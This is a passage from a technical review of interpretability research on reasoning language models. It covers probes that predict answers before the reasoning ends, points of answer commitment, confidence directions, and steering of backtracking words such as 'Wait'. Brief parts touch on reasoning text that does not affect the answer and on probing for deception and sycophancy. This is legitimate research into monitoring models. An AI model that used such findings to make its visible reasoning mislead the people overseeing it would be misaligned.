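The contrast between easy and hard questions is strong for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. The measure also does not capture a constant lead. If the probe were always 20 points ahead of the monitor, their slopes would match and the score would be zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was somewhat ahead. The savings for R1 in the table come from stopping at 95% confidence. The paper's abstract gives savings of "up to 80%" on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The accuracy of 100.8% means about one extra correct answer on a test set of 157 questions.

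It is harder to judge how much of the MMLU gap reflects hidden information. Boppana and colleagues instructed the monitor not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. A reader without those restrictions could often predict R1's answer by working out the right one, since R1 is usually right on such questions. They did not train a probe on a second model's activations, so their result doesn't show whether the probe detects an answer specific to R1 or the answer any strong model would give. It does show that the trace continues long after its outcome has become predictable, which is enough if the goal is to save tokens.

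### Turning back between traces and within them

Boppana and colleagues used the same probe to test whether turning back reflects real uncertainty. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 20 reversals, reconsiderations or sudden realisations per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the remaining traces. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 53 and 96.

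According to the abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The counts support a weaker claim. If all R1's traces were equally long, about a quarter of the moments would fall in traces where the probe was confident throughout. The other group would also include traces where confidence stayed low throughout, so a trace can belong to it without a large shift. Difficulty could explain the difference between the groups, since a hard question lowers the probe's confidence and gives the model more to recheck.

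Within a trace, reconsiderations were not consistently more common after a shift in the leading answer's probability. The team defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points from one step to the next and looked at the following ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one, and GPT-OSS reconsidered within ten steps in 59% of cases after a shift and 35% of cases without one. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no such difference, and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after a shift. The results also depended on how large a change the team counted as a shift.

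In one example, the probe's prediction and the model's text did change together. R1 was asked what a print statement outputs in Python 3. Its reasoning first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 its reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. The probe's high confidence just before the switch gave no warning of the correction.

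### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

If R1's answer is often predictable at the start of a trace, a probe might be able to predict it before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They recorded the residual stream at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the model starts to write. They used 500 training questions per task to compute the difference-in-means direction between runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no". They then scored 500 new questions by how closely each question's activations aligned with that direction.

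The four tasks were to spot anachronisms, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and decide whether a conclusion follows from premises. The table shows the probe's results alongside the five models' average gain in accuracy from reasoning in text.

| Task | Average gain from reasoning | AUROC across models |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
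| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports plausibility | +9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 |

Cox and colleagues point out that the probes are weakest on logical deduction, where the models most need to reason in text. This pattern holds only roughly across tasks, since reasoning helped almost as much on sports plausibility and the probes were still strong there. Within logical deduction, the relation across models runs the other way. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, and the probes predicted its answers best of the five models. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and the probes predicted its answers worst.

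A model can still change its answer after a probe has predicted it from the activations. In a separate test, Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models mostly did not need their own reasoning to reach the same answer. But when the researchers inserted reasoning that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite conclusion, answers on the anachronism task flipped in 52% to 78% of cases. The probe had predicted the original answers on that task almost perfectly, so it was predicting the answer the model would give if nothing in the text contradicted it.

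The direction probably represents something simpler than a decision. When the team converted the directions into the tokens they make more likely, the results were general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A model that represents a soldier's iPhone at Iwo Jima as impossible has in effect answered the question, but another model reading the same sentence would very likely represent it the same way. This study also lacks a control in which a second model reads the same text.

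Adding the direction during generation often changed the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of equal length. One steered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, the intervention continued through the final answer, so it may have partly influenced those tokens directly.

All five models are chat models. On GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models compute more of the answer in the text.

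### The point after which the answer stays put

A trace that does need its reasoning must settle somewhere along the way. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for that point in three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B) on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

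i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The evidence that commitment is sudden comes from the size of the largest rise in confidence, which for gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence also stayed high after the boundary. The definition alone does not show suddenness, because every trace has a largest rise, even one whose confidence increases evenly. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model, with Gemma often reaching it after 13% to 23% of the tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

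Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers only after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. They call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That description is too strong when more of the numbers are corrupted. When they changed half the later numbers, the model switched answers in 28% of runs, so it can still draw on that text when forced to answer.

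Much of the text after the boundary looks like doubt, and sentences opening with "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common there as before it. A probe trained to predict the word "wait" would therefore often be predicting a check that doesn't change the answer. Boppana and colleagues found more turning back in uncertain traces than in confident ones, but they compared different traces, not two parts of the same trace, so the two results are compatible.

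The study also sorted every sentence into one of three stages: "no-guess", where the model has no confident answer; "mid-guess", where it is confident in an answer it will later abandon; and "final-guess", where it is confident in the answer it will keep. Distinguishing mid-guess from final-guess sentences means predicting whether the model will change its answer, which is close to predicting whether its reasoning will turn back. Some wrong guesses recur across runs. When gpt-oss-20b answered the same mathematics problem twice, the two sets of abandoned guesses had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical.

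The team trained attention probes on mathematics problems to read the stage from the activation at the end of each recent sentence. A probe signals commitment after two "final-guess" readings in a row. On new problems of the same kind, the signal came before the boundary in 6% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 2% of Qwen's, and the reported detection rates were 92% and 98%. For Gemma, the detection rate was 62%, and the probe missed a quarter of the traces. On other benchmarks, the probes fired too early in 0% to 21% of traces.

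These detection rates appear to include late firings. The paper describes a detection as firing within two steps of the boundary, but the detected, early and missed traces already add up to roughly 100%. Qwen's median delay was 19% of the trace, or 19 sentences in a trace of 100, and the probe fired exactly at the boundary in only 4% of cases. The probe is good at detecting that the model has committed, often some time afterwards, but the results don't show that it can predict where the boundary will come.

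Stopping when the probe fires still works fairly well. On held-out mathematics problems, stopping gpt-oss-20b after the probe fired on five consecutive readings kept 98% of the model's accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. Stopping after it fired once kept 89% of the accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. On logic puzzles, a probe trained on mathematics saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

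Forced answering can register a shift late. In the earlier example about the binary digits of 66666, resampling showed the odds shifting when the model chose a new method, well before a forced answer would have changed. Judged by resampling, some of these boundaries may therefore come too late. Scalena and colleagues also dropped all traces in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Their boundaries therefore describe problems where the reasoning made a large difference, and even there, much of the text came after the answer had settled.

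Probes have also been trained to predict how much of a trace remains. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided mathematics traces into tenths and trained linear probes on three small reasoning models to predict which tenth a token belongs to. The best probe for each model was right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. Part of the signal may be the token's position, since the 500th token is usually near the beginning of a trace. How much remains is also uncertain, because continuations sampled from the same partial trace differ in length.

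### Where the answer is readable early

These studies suggest that probes can read an answer early mostly when the model has little need to reason. Probes could read R1's choices almost immediately on recall questions, but only gradually on graduate-level science questions. In small chat models, the answers to logical deductions were the hardest to read in advance. An early, confident prediction from a probe is therefore useful for stopping reasoning that adds nothing. Probes can read less from early activations on harder questions, where forecasting the next turn in the model's reasoning would be more useful.

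*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to conflict with the findings above. The researchers tested nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to see which token they make most likely. At each step, they checked whether the activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks gave the same result at 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and benchmark.

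That correlation depends heavily on one benchmark, a planning task called ProsQA, and a rank-based version (−0.25) was not statistically significant. Low agreement can reflect early commitment, but it also results when the text mentions the correct answer early, perhaps while listing the options, and the activations do not yet favour it. Because Li and colleagues track the correct answer, their measure does not detect commitment to a wrong one. Still, most of the mismatches they detected (58%) were steps where the reading had stopped changing while the text went on. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged.

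The fairest comparison tests different models on the same questions. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on smaller versions of R1 answering MMLU questions. Averaged over the trace, the best probe's accuracy rose from 55% for the version with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% for the one with 32 billion, and it was 88% for the full model. This is consistent with larger models recalling the answer outright more often and smaller ones having to work it out. But part of the rise may come from the probes. Many layers' probes failed altogether on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, which the team thinks may be due to a fault in the training.

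## Confidence signals that precede turning back

A model may turn back because it doubts its current line of reasoning. If so, a measure of its confidence might predict the next turn even on hard questions, where a probe can't yet read the answer. Two teams have extracted such measures from activations. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used a guessing game, and Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, used the model's own statements of how sure it was. Both teams could make models turn back more or less often by steering, but there is much less evidence that the measures predict when a model will turn back on its own.

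### A direction built from a guessing game

Jiang and colleagues looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that represents value, the reinforcement learning term for how well the current course of action is likely to turn out. Mathematics traces have no running score from which to learn this direction, so they used a game that has one. A player receives a paragraph and must rewrite it to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The player gets +1 or −1 after each attempt, has up to five attempts, and then moves on to a new paragraph under the same rule. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games with rules drawn from a pool of 50. In each, the player discovers the rule at a randomly chosen paragraph between the second and the sixth. Qwen3-8B only read the games.

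The direction comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. In the paper's example, the player starts with "I just ate a sandwich", adds a dash, and continues "and I absolutely loved it". The dash satisfies the rule, so success is certain from there on. For each of the N games, the team subtracted the average activation before that token from the average activation after it, and then averaged the differences:

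v = (1/N) Σ (h̄_after − h̄_before)

They score a passage s by the average cosine similarity between its activations and this direction:

val(s) = (1/|s|) Σₜ (hₜ · v) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors. If h is (3, 1) and v is (2, −1), the cosine is 5 / (√10 × √5), or about 0.71.

On 25 new rules, the direction distinguished tokens after the rule was satisfied from tokens before it, with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. The same method reached about 0.8 on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. This shows that the direction doesn't depend on particular rules. However, the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph than the "before" tokens, so a direction that only tracked position could also do well on this test.

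Evidence from other tasks makes a pure position effect unlikely. The team had Qwen3-8B answer 455 AIME questions and then asked it 100 times per question whether its answer was correct. The average reading over the ten tokens before its reply separated the questions where it mostly said yes from the others with an AUROC above 0.75. When the team wrote the reply for the model, the reading was higher on "yes" than on "no", but it was higher on "no" when they asked whether the answer was incorrect.

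The results on computer code are harder to reconcile with the idea that the direction represents value. Jiang and colleagues took 225 correct programs and altered each in several ways. The readings were higher for the originals, most clearly when the alteration was shuffling the lines (the averages were 1.05 standard deviations apart) or replacing the variable names with single letters (0.69). Programs with real bugs or syntax errors were harder to distinguish from the originals. But a program with renamed variables still works, so the readings differed more after a harmless change of style than after errors that would make the program fail. The direction may partly represent how ordinary the text is to the model.

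### Readings around a turn

To study turning back, the team generated ten traces for each of the 455 AIME questions and searched them for 13 phrases, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Let me recheck". Of the 4,550 traces, 1,584 contained at least one. These traces had lower readings on average than the other 2,966, and the difference remained when the team compared 500-token stretches at the same distance from the start. When the team lined up the traces at the phrase, the average reading showed a sharp drop.

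It is unclear whether the drop comes early enough to be a warning. The paper describes it as occurring "at" the backtracking event in the main text, but "right before" it in a figure caption. A drop at the token "Wait" would only reflect a word that the model has already written. Even a drop a few tokens earlier might reflect the preceding words, since people and models often write that a result looks wrong before they write "Wait". Jiang and colleagues did not compare the reading with a predictor that uses only the text.

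They report no lead time for turning back, and no score for individual events. All their results on it are group averages, which can differ reliably even when single readings are of little use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reading averages 0.10 just before a turn and 0.12 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in both groups. With 1,584 traces, the standard error of the first average is 0.001, so the gap of 0.02 could hardly be chance. But the groups are only half a standard deviation apart, and for two bell curves with equal spread

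AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is that distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.5 the AUROC is 0.64. A monitor that used such a reading to warn of turns would raise a great many false alarms.

The averages control only for length, so the difference between whole traces could also come from question difficulty, as it could in Boppana and colleagues' comparison of confident and uncertain traces. The traces are also short for this kind of problem. Only 17% ran past 5,500 tokens, whereas the larger Qwen3 32B averaged about 14,500 tokens per AIME problem in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3 models can run with or without long reasoning, and these traces may come from the shorter mode.

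Steering gave clearer results. When Jiang and colleagues added the direction to the layer-21 activations at every token, fewer traces contained a phrase of turning back, and more did when they subtracted it. Steering also changed how likely the model was to say that an unfinished solution would turn out correct. Directions from several later layers had similar effects. The direction can therefore influence whether a model turns back, although the measure counts phrases and so doesn't distinguish a quick check from a change of method.

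### Training can raise the signal for arbitrary words

A confidence reading could also mislead if training changes it for reasons unrelated to the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer one arbitrary word each, such as "accordion" or "grapefruit", using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After training, the copies picked their word from a short list 88% of the time, up from 27%. The training did not use the value direction, but the preferred word had the highest reading on the list in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. The increase occurred in 44 of the 50 copies.

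The effect also appeared when the researchers placed the preferred word in unrelated, ordinary sentences written as the model's own response. The word's reading rose about 25 times as much as those of control words, but it did not rise when the word appeared in the user's prompt. The researchers also told 20 of the copies to use the preferred word when naming things in a program. The programs became shorter and had fewer comments, as they did when the researchers steered towards high value. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

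A trace could therefore look more promising because it contains a word that training happened to reward. The team measured comments and length here, and did not test whether a preferred word also makes the model less likely to turn back. The change in ranking is modest, since the preferred word came first in just over a third of trials. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of grade-school mathematics problems also raised the readings on new problems from that set, but not on a different mathematics benchmark. The rise may reflect real improvement, but an alarm threshold chosen before the training would no longer suit the new readings.

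### What happens after an answer proposal

Cheng and colleagues looked for turning back at a more precise point, the end of an answer proposal. They sampled about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, one set of grade-school problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model picked out the proposals, and about 89% of the sentences it picked matched the researchers' labels.

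| Model | Traces with only one answer | Average proposals in those traces | Earlier proposals followed by a word such as "Wait" | Final proposals followed by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

Most traces propose a single answer and then repeat it several times. The number of proposals did not consistently rise with difficulty. Among traces with one answer, Qwen 3 averaged 8.7 proposals on AIME problems, 7.0 on grade-school problems and 4.1 on graduate-level science questions. *First Try Matters* (2025), by contrast, found more reflection on easier problems. It also found that the share of reflections that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%.

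The count of unique answers leaves out some changes of mind, because the labelling rules exclude guesses such as "maybe the answer is 5", even when the model considers one and then drops it. Cheng and colleagues also did not study turns in the middle of a calculation, before the model has proposed any answer. Their results therefore apply to the point where a model could stop but continues, usually to check the same answer again.

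About 13% of proposals are the last in their trace, so always predicting that the model will go on would be right about 87% of the time without using any activations.

### Steering with stated confidence

After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues appended a sentence in which the model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 9. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than sampling a single digit. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for 7, 8 and 9 give a confidence of 8.1. They then computed a difference-in-means direction from up to 100 high-confidence proposals and as many low-confidence ones. For comparison, they built a commitment direction directly from the behaviour they wanted to control, by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones.

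The confidence and commitment directions changed the chance of turning back about equally. In Qwen 3, subtracting the confidence direction at the last token of a proposal raised the probability that the next word was one of seven backtracking words by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22. With the commitment direction, the rise was 40 points and the fall was 24. The commitment direction had much less effect on Qwen 3's stated confidence. Moving from negative to positive steering shifted stated confidence by 1.2 points on the ten-point scale with the commitment direction, compared with 4.3 points with the confidence direction.

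This asymmetry suggests that the confidence direction captures something broader than the choice of the next word. The team examined which tokens each direction makes more likely. One end of Olmo's confidence direction made words such as "flawless" more likely, and the other end did the same for words such as "questionable". Its commitment direction made the marker that closes the reasoning more likely and words such as "But" and "However" less likely. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the most effective layers.

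Stated confidence tends to rise through a trace, so the confidence direction could have been a position signal. To test this, the researchers matched high- and low-confidence proposals by position in the trace. Matching removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the steering effect on turning back.

Steering was less effective at ending the reasoning than at suppressing "Wait". At earlier proposals where the model had been about to turn back, adding the full-strength confidence direction lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71 points, but it raised the share of runs that ended their reasoning within the next 128 tokens by only 10 to 26 points. In many runs, the model evidently kept reasoning without using a backtracking word. Inserting a confident sentence, such as one calling the answer final, raised the share of runs that ended within 128 tokens by 16 to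 44 points, but had a smaller effect on backtracking words than steering did.

The team then steered continuously from each proposal onwards, at strengths chosen for each model. After earlier proposals, adding confidence shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed 4.18 further proposals. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points when they added confidence and 1.2 when they subtracted it.

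Those changes are small partly because the proposed answer is often already right. Cheng and colleagues also looked at wrong proposals on questions that the model had answered correctly in some trace. Without steering, the models recovered in 16% or 17% of continuations. With added confidence, that fell to 11% for Olmo, 15% for Qwen and 14% for the distilled model. The samples are small, with 57 to 65 proposals per model, but they suggest that steering removes some useful corrections along with the redundant checks.

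Weak steering from the start of the trace shortened responses by 8% to 20% on average. Olmo's accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, though with only 30 problems that drop could be due to chance. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering shortened responses less but avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

### Why strong steering can go with weak prediction

Stated confidence itself is a poor guide to whether a model will stop. Across all models and datasets, its rank correlation with commitment was 0.15. The highest possible value was only 0.59, because commitment is a yes-or-no label and few proposals are final. If q is the share of final proposals and there are no ties in the score, the correlation is related to AUROC by

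ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) √(3q(1 − q))

With q a little over 0.13, a perfect ordering gives a correlation of about 0.59, so a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. Comparing proposals within the same trace gave a correlation of 0.22 out of a possible 0.57, or an AUROC of roughly 0.69. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the pooled correlation was 0.01, so stated confidence gave almost no information about when the model would settle on its wrong answer.

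The activations contain more information than the stated number. Cheng and colleagues report no AUROC or lead time, but they correlate each proposal's position along both directions with whether it was final. They used 500 test proposals per model, about half final. The last column below uses the formula to convert those correlations. "Range" means the distance between the effects of negative and positive steering.

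| Model | Direction | Range in probability of turning back | Range in stated confidence | AUROC for final proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.7 | 0.78 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.3 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.1 | 0.50 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

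The gap between steering and prediction is clearest in the distilled model. Steering along the confidence direction affected turning back more in this model than in the other two, yet the reading along that direction distinguished final proposals from earlier ones no better than chance. Cheng and colleagues note that Olmo and Qwen were trained with reinforcement learning and the distilled model was not. They suggest that such training might link confidence to stopping, but with only three models, this is still a hypothesis.

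The commitment direction predicts well but very late, because it is read at the last token of the proposal, when the next token may already be "Wait". A simple rule that calls a proposal final unless a backtracking word follows would have an AUROC of about 0.80 for Olmo, 0.76 for Qwen and 0.80 for the distilled model, based on the frequencies in the earlier table. The confidence direction beats this rule only for Qwen. None of these results shows that a model's decision to go on can be read from its activations a sentence before the proposal ends.

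Steering and prediction can come apart because they depend on different quantities. Suppose the log-odds of "Wait" are the sum of two parts, x for the reading along a direction and z for everything else that matters. In ordinary traces, let x have a standard deviation of 0.5 and z one of 2. If we push x down by 4 where the odds are even, the probability of "Wait" falls from 50% to 2%. But because x hardly varies by itself, its correlation with the log-odds is only

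0.5 / √(0.5² + 2²) = 0.24

The push in this example is eight times the normal variation. Cheng and colleagues scaled their steering by the average length of an activation, and the single-token effects in the table above come from adding a vector of that full length. They acknowledge that the models may not use the direction to that extent on their own. Shih and colleagues raised the same concern about steering vectors that lost most of their effect when scaled down to the size that occurs naturally.

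Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared reading and steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. A logistic-regression probe recognised high-stakes conversations from a new source better than the difference in means did, with an AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.737. The difference in means was better for steering the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a conversation was high-stakes. At double strength, it shifted that judgement by 1.34 times the natural gap between the two classes, compared with 0.32 times for the logistic-regression direction. Reading worked best at the 20th layer and steering at layers 6 to 10. They found the same split between reading and steering for deception. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the difference in means read best and a logistic-regression variant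 steered best, perhaps because the example replies differed only in their last words.

The opposite failure also occurs, where a property is readable but steering has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains this by how the added vector d passes through the model's final output step C:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

If C(d) barely changes the scores of the relevant tokens, adding d does little, even if a probe can detect the property well. At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, flexible probes could decode five kinds of concept with scores above 0.7, but the output step could not decode them from that layer, and steering with them had no effect. The commitment direction mostly promotes and suppresses connecting words, which may help explain why it affects the next token so directly.

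### "Wait" before and after the answer

The studies above detect turning back mainly by looking for particular words, but the same word can introduce different reasoning steps. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer at successive points in a trace and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the digits' probabilities. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability typically jumped suddenly. They located the jump at the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four.

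Before the jump, "Wait" often introduced an objection or a new idea, as in "Wait, but in this case", while after the jump it typically introduced a check, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". In the multiplication trace at the start of this report, "Wait" comes after the wrong total of 368 and leads to a correction. If the model had written "Wait" after reaching 378, the word would probably have introduced a check. Hwang and colleagues call the first use "rethink" and the second "recall". But they sort the words only by position, so a pointless check before the jump also counts as rethinking.

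The usefulness of the first kind depends on the model. Hwang and colleagues compared the R1 distillation with s1.1-32B, which started from the same base model but learned to reason from about 1,000 examples. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many "Wait"s as the R1 distillation, but a "Wait" from the R1 distillation was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the correct answer's probability within the next 384 tokens. Small-scale training seems to have taught s1.1 to write "Wait" more successfully than it taught the model to correct itself afterward.

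"Wait" is also more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. At the start of a new paragraph, the R1 distillation gave the word an average probability of 25.8% in those traces and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right answer. A probe trained to predict the word could therefore score above chance by detecting hard questions. The words do affect the model's answers, though. When the researchers prevented this model from writing "Wait", "Alternatively" and three other words associated with wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while the accuracy of s1.1 rose by one percentage point.

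Keyword labels can distort a probe's score in either direction. Let s be the share of keyword events that are real revisions, with checks making up the rest. The AUROC for the keyword is then a weighted average:

AUROC_word = s × AUROC_revision + (1 − s) × AUROC_check

If one event in five is a revision and the rest are checks, a probe that predicts revisions with an AUROC of 0.9 and checks at chance would score only 0.58 overall, while one that predicts checks at 0.9 and revisions at chance would score 0.82. A drop in the value direction's reading before "Wait" could also come from either kind of event. The phrase list that Jiang and colleagues used even counts "actually" in sentences where nothing changes.

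Keyword lists also miss corrections that the model doesn't announce, and how many they miss depends on the model. On grade-school problems in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the R1 models seldom corrected planted errors openly, but Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder problems. If a drop in confidence leads to a silent correction, a keyword list would count the drop as a false alarm.

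Labels based on the content of a turn avoid some of these problems. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used their severity grades to show that a single early repair in Qwen3-8B's AIME traces was often compatible with a correct answer. In incorrect traces, moderate to severe backtracking more often persisted and clustered late. A confidence probe trained on any "Wait" would treat these two patterns alike.

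A stricter label could count a turn only when the model's next proposal gives a different answer. Under that rule, 84% to 89% of the traces that Cheng and colleagues collected would contain no turn, so researchers would need many more traces to train and test a probe.

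## Intervention studies: the features and circuits behind turning back

Other researchers start from the behaviour instead of confidence. They collect places where a model turned back, extract a direction or a set of features from the activations there, and change those activations to see whether the behaviour changes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* with three distillations of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models that learned to reason by imitating R1's traces.

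The models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, solved 500 tasks ranging from spatial puzzles to causal reasoning. GPT-4o split the traces into passages and gave each one of six labels: restating the task, deducing, recalling facts, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking, which it defined as deciding to change approach. For each behaviour and layer, the steering vector is

u = (mean activation in passages with the label) − (mean activation over all traces)

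The first average covers up to ten tokens of each passage, plus the token just before it. To choose a layer, the team estimated how much adding u would change the model's next-token predictions. They used attribution patching, which replaces a separate run for each vector with an estimate from the gradient:

ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂a

L measures the change in the predictions, and the gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes with each number in the activation a. For turning back, the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation responded most at layer 12 of 32, excluding early layers that mostly encode the current word.

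On 50 new tasks, adding the vector raised the share of text that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it lowered that share. The vector was moderately similar to the one for expressing uncertainty. The experiment measured how often the behaviour occurred, so it doesn't show whether the extra turns improved any answers. The vector also includes activations from the turn itself, so it may represent the wording of a turn already under way rather than what led to it.

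### A signal that the base model already has

Ward and colleagues, whose direction made a small reasoning model write "Wait" far more often, used activations from before the model turned back. In 300 traces from the Llama distillation, they took each sentence that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking and averaged the activations in a five-token window starting 12 tokens before it. This window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence.

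A steering vector taken from before the turn worked better than one taken from the turn itself. Without steering, "wait" and "hmm" made up 0.7% of the model's words. At a steering strength of 6, a vector from about 12 tokens before the turn raised this to 5.3%, while a vector from the turn itself raised it to 2.9%. At strength 12 the shares were 52% and 10%, but text in which about half the words are "wait" or "hmm" is hardly reasoning.

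The team then fed the same traces to Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made the distillation, and computed the vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the original at making the reasoning model turn back. Neither vector made the base model turn back at any strength. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that the reasoning model later learned to use for turning back.

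The base model was reading text that another model had written, so the signal must have been recoverable from the text. Much of the outcome distribution was likewise recoverable when Gemma read Llama's traces.

Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the vector simply raises the odds of the word "Wait". The base model's layer-10 vector did not noticeably favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers favoured these words but were less effective for steering, so the layer-10 vector must work through what later layers compute from it. It also had a much larger effect than random noise, the average activation, or vectors for deduction and for restating the problem, although noise alone produced some extra "Wait"s.

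The direction is also active in many passages where the model doesn't turn back, so it can't be the whole cause. It has an effect only at moderate or greater strength. Ward and colleagues also tested whether it represents uncertainty, but didn't reach a conclusion.

Their results depend on keyword counts, a rough measure of backtracking. In unsteered traces, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking, and 65% of all the sentences it labelled as backtracking contained the keyword. At steering strength 12, the first figure fell to 48%. The researchers also judged keyword sentences themselves and accepted about 83% as real backtracking. All of these results come from one pair of models.

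### Features that promote and suppress "Wait"

A difference in means can mix several causes into one vector. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, tried to separate them in the same pair of models with a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. It reads both models' activations at the same token and reconstructs them from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

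f = ReLU(W_B a_B + W_R a_R + b)

a′_B = D_B f + c_B and a′_R = D_R f + c_R

Here B is the base model and R is the reasoning model. a is a real activation, a′ is its reconstruction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. f lists how active each feature is. Each feature has a direction in each model, given by a column of D_B or D_R. If that direction is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature belongs mainly to the first.

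The crosscoder had 32,768 features at layer 15. To find those that affect "Wait", the team let M(x) be the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings as the next token after text x. The contribution of feature j is the drop in M when that feature is set to zero:

mⱼ = M(x) − M(x with fⱼ = 0)

Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every feature and every text. Latent attribution estimates all the contributions from a single gradient:

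mⱼ ≈ fⱼ (vⱼ · ∇M)

where vⱼ is the feature's direction in the reasoning model. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of it raises M by 0.03, its contribution is about 0.06, or six percentage points. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, so it can be wrong for large changes.
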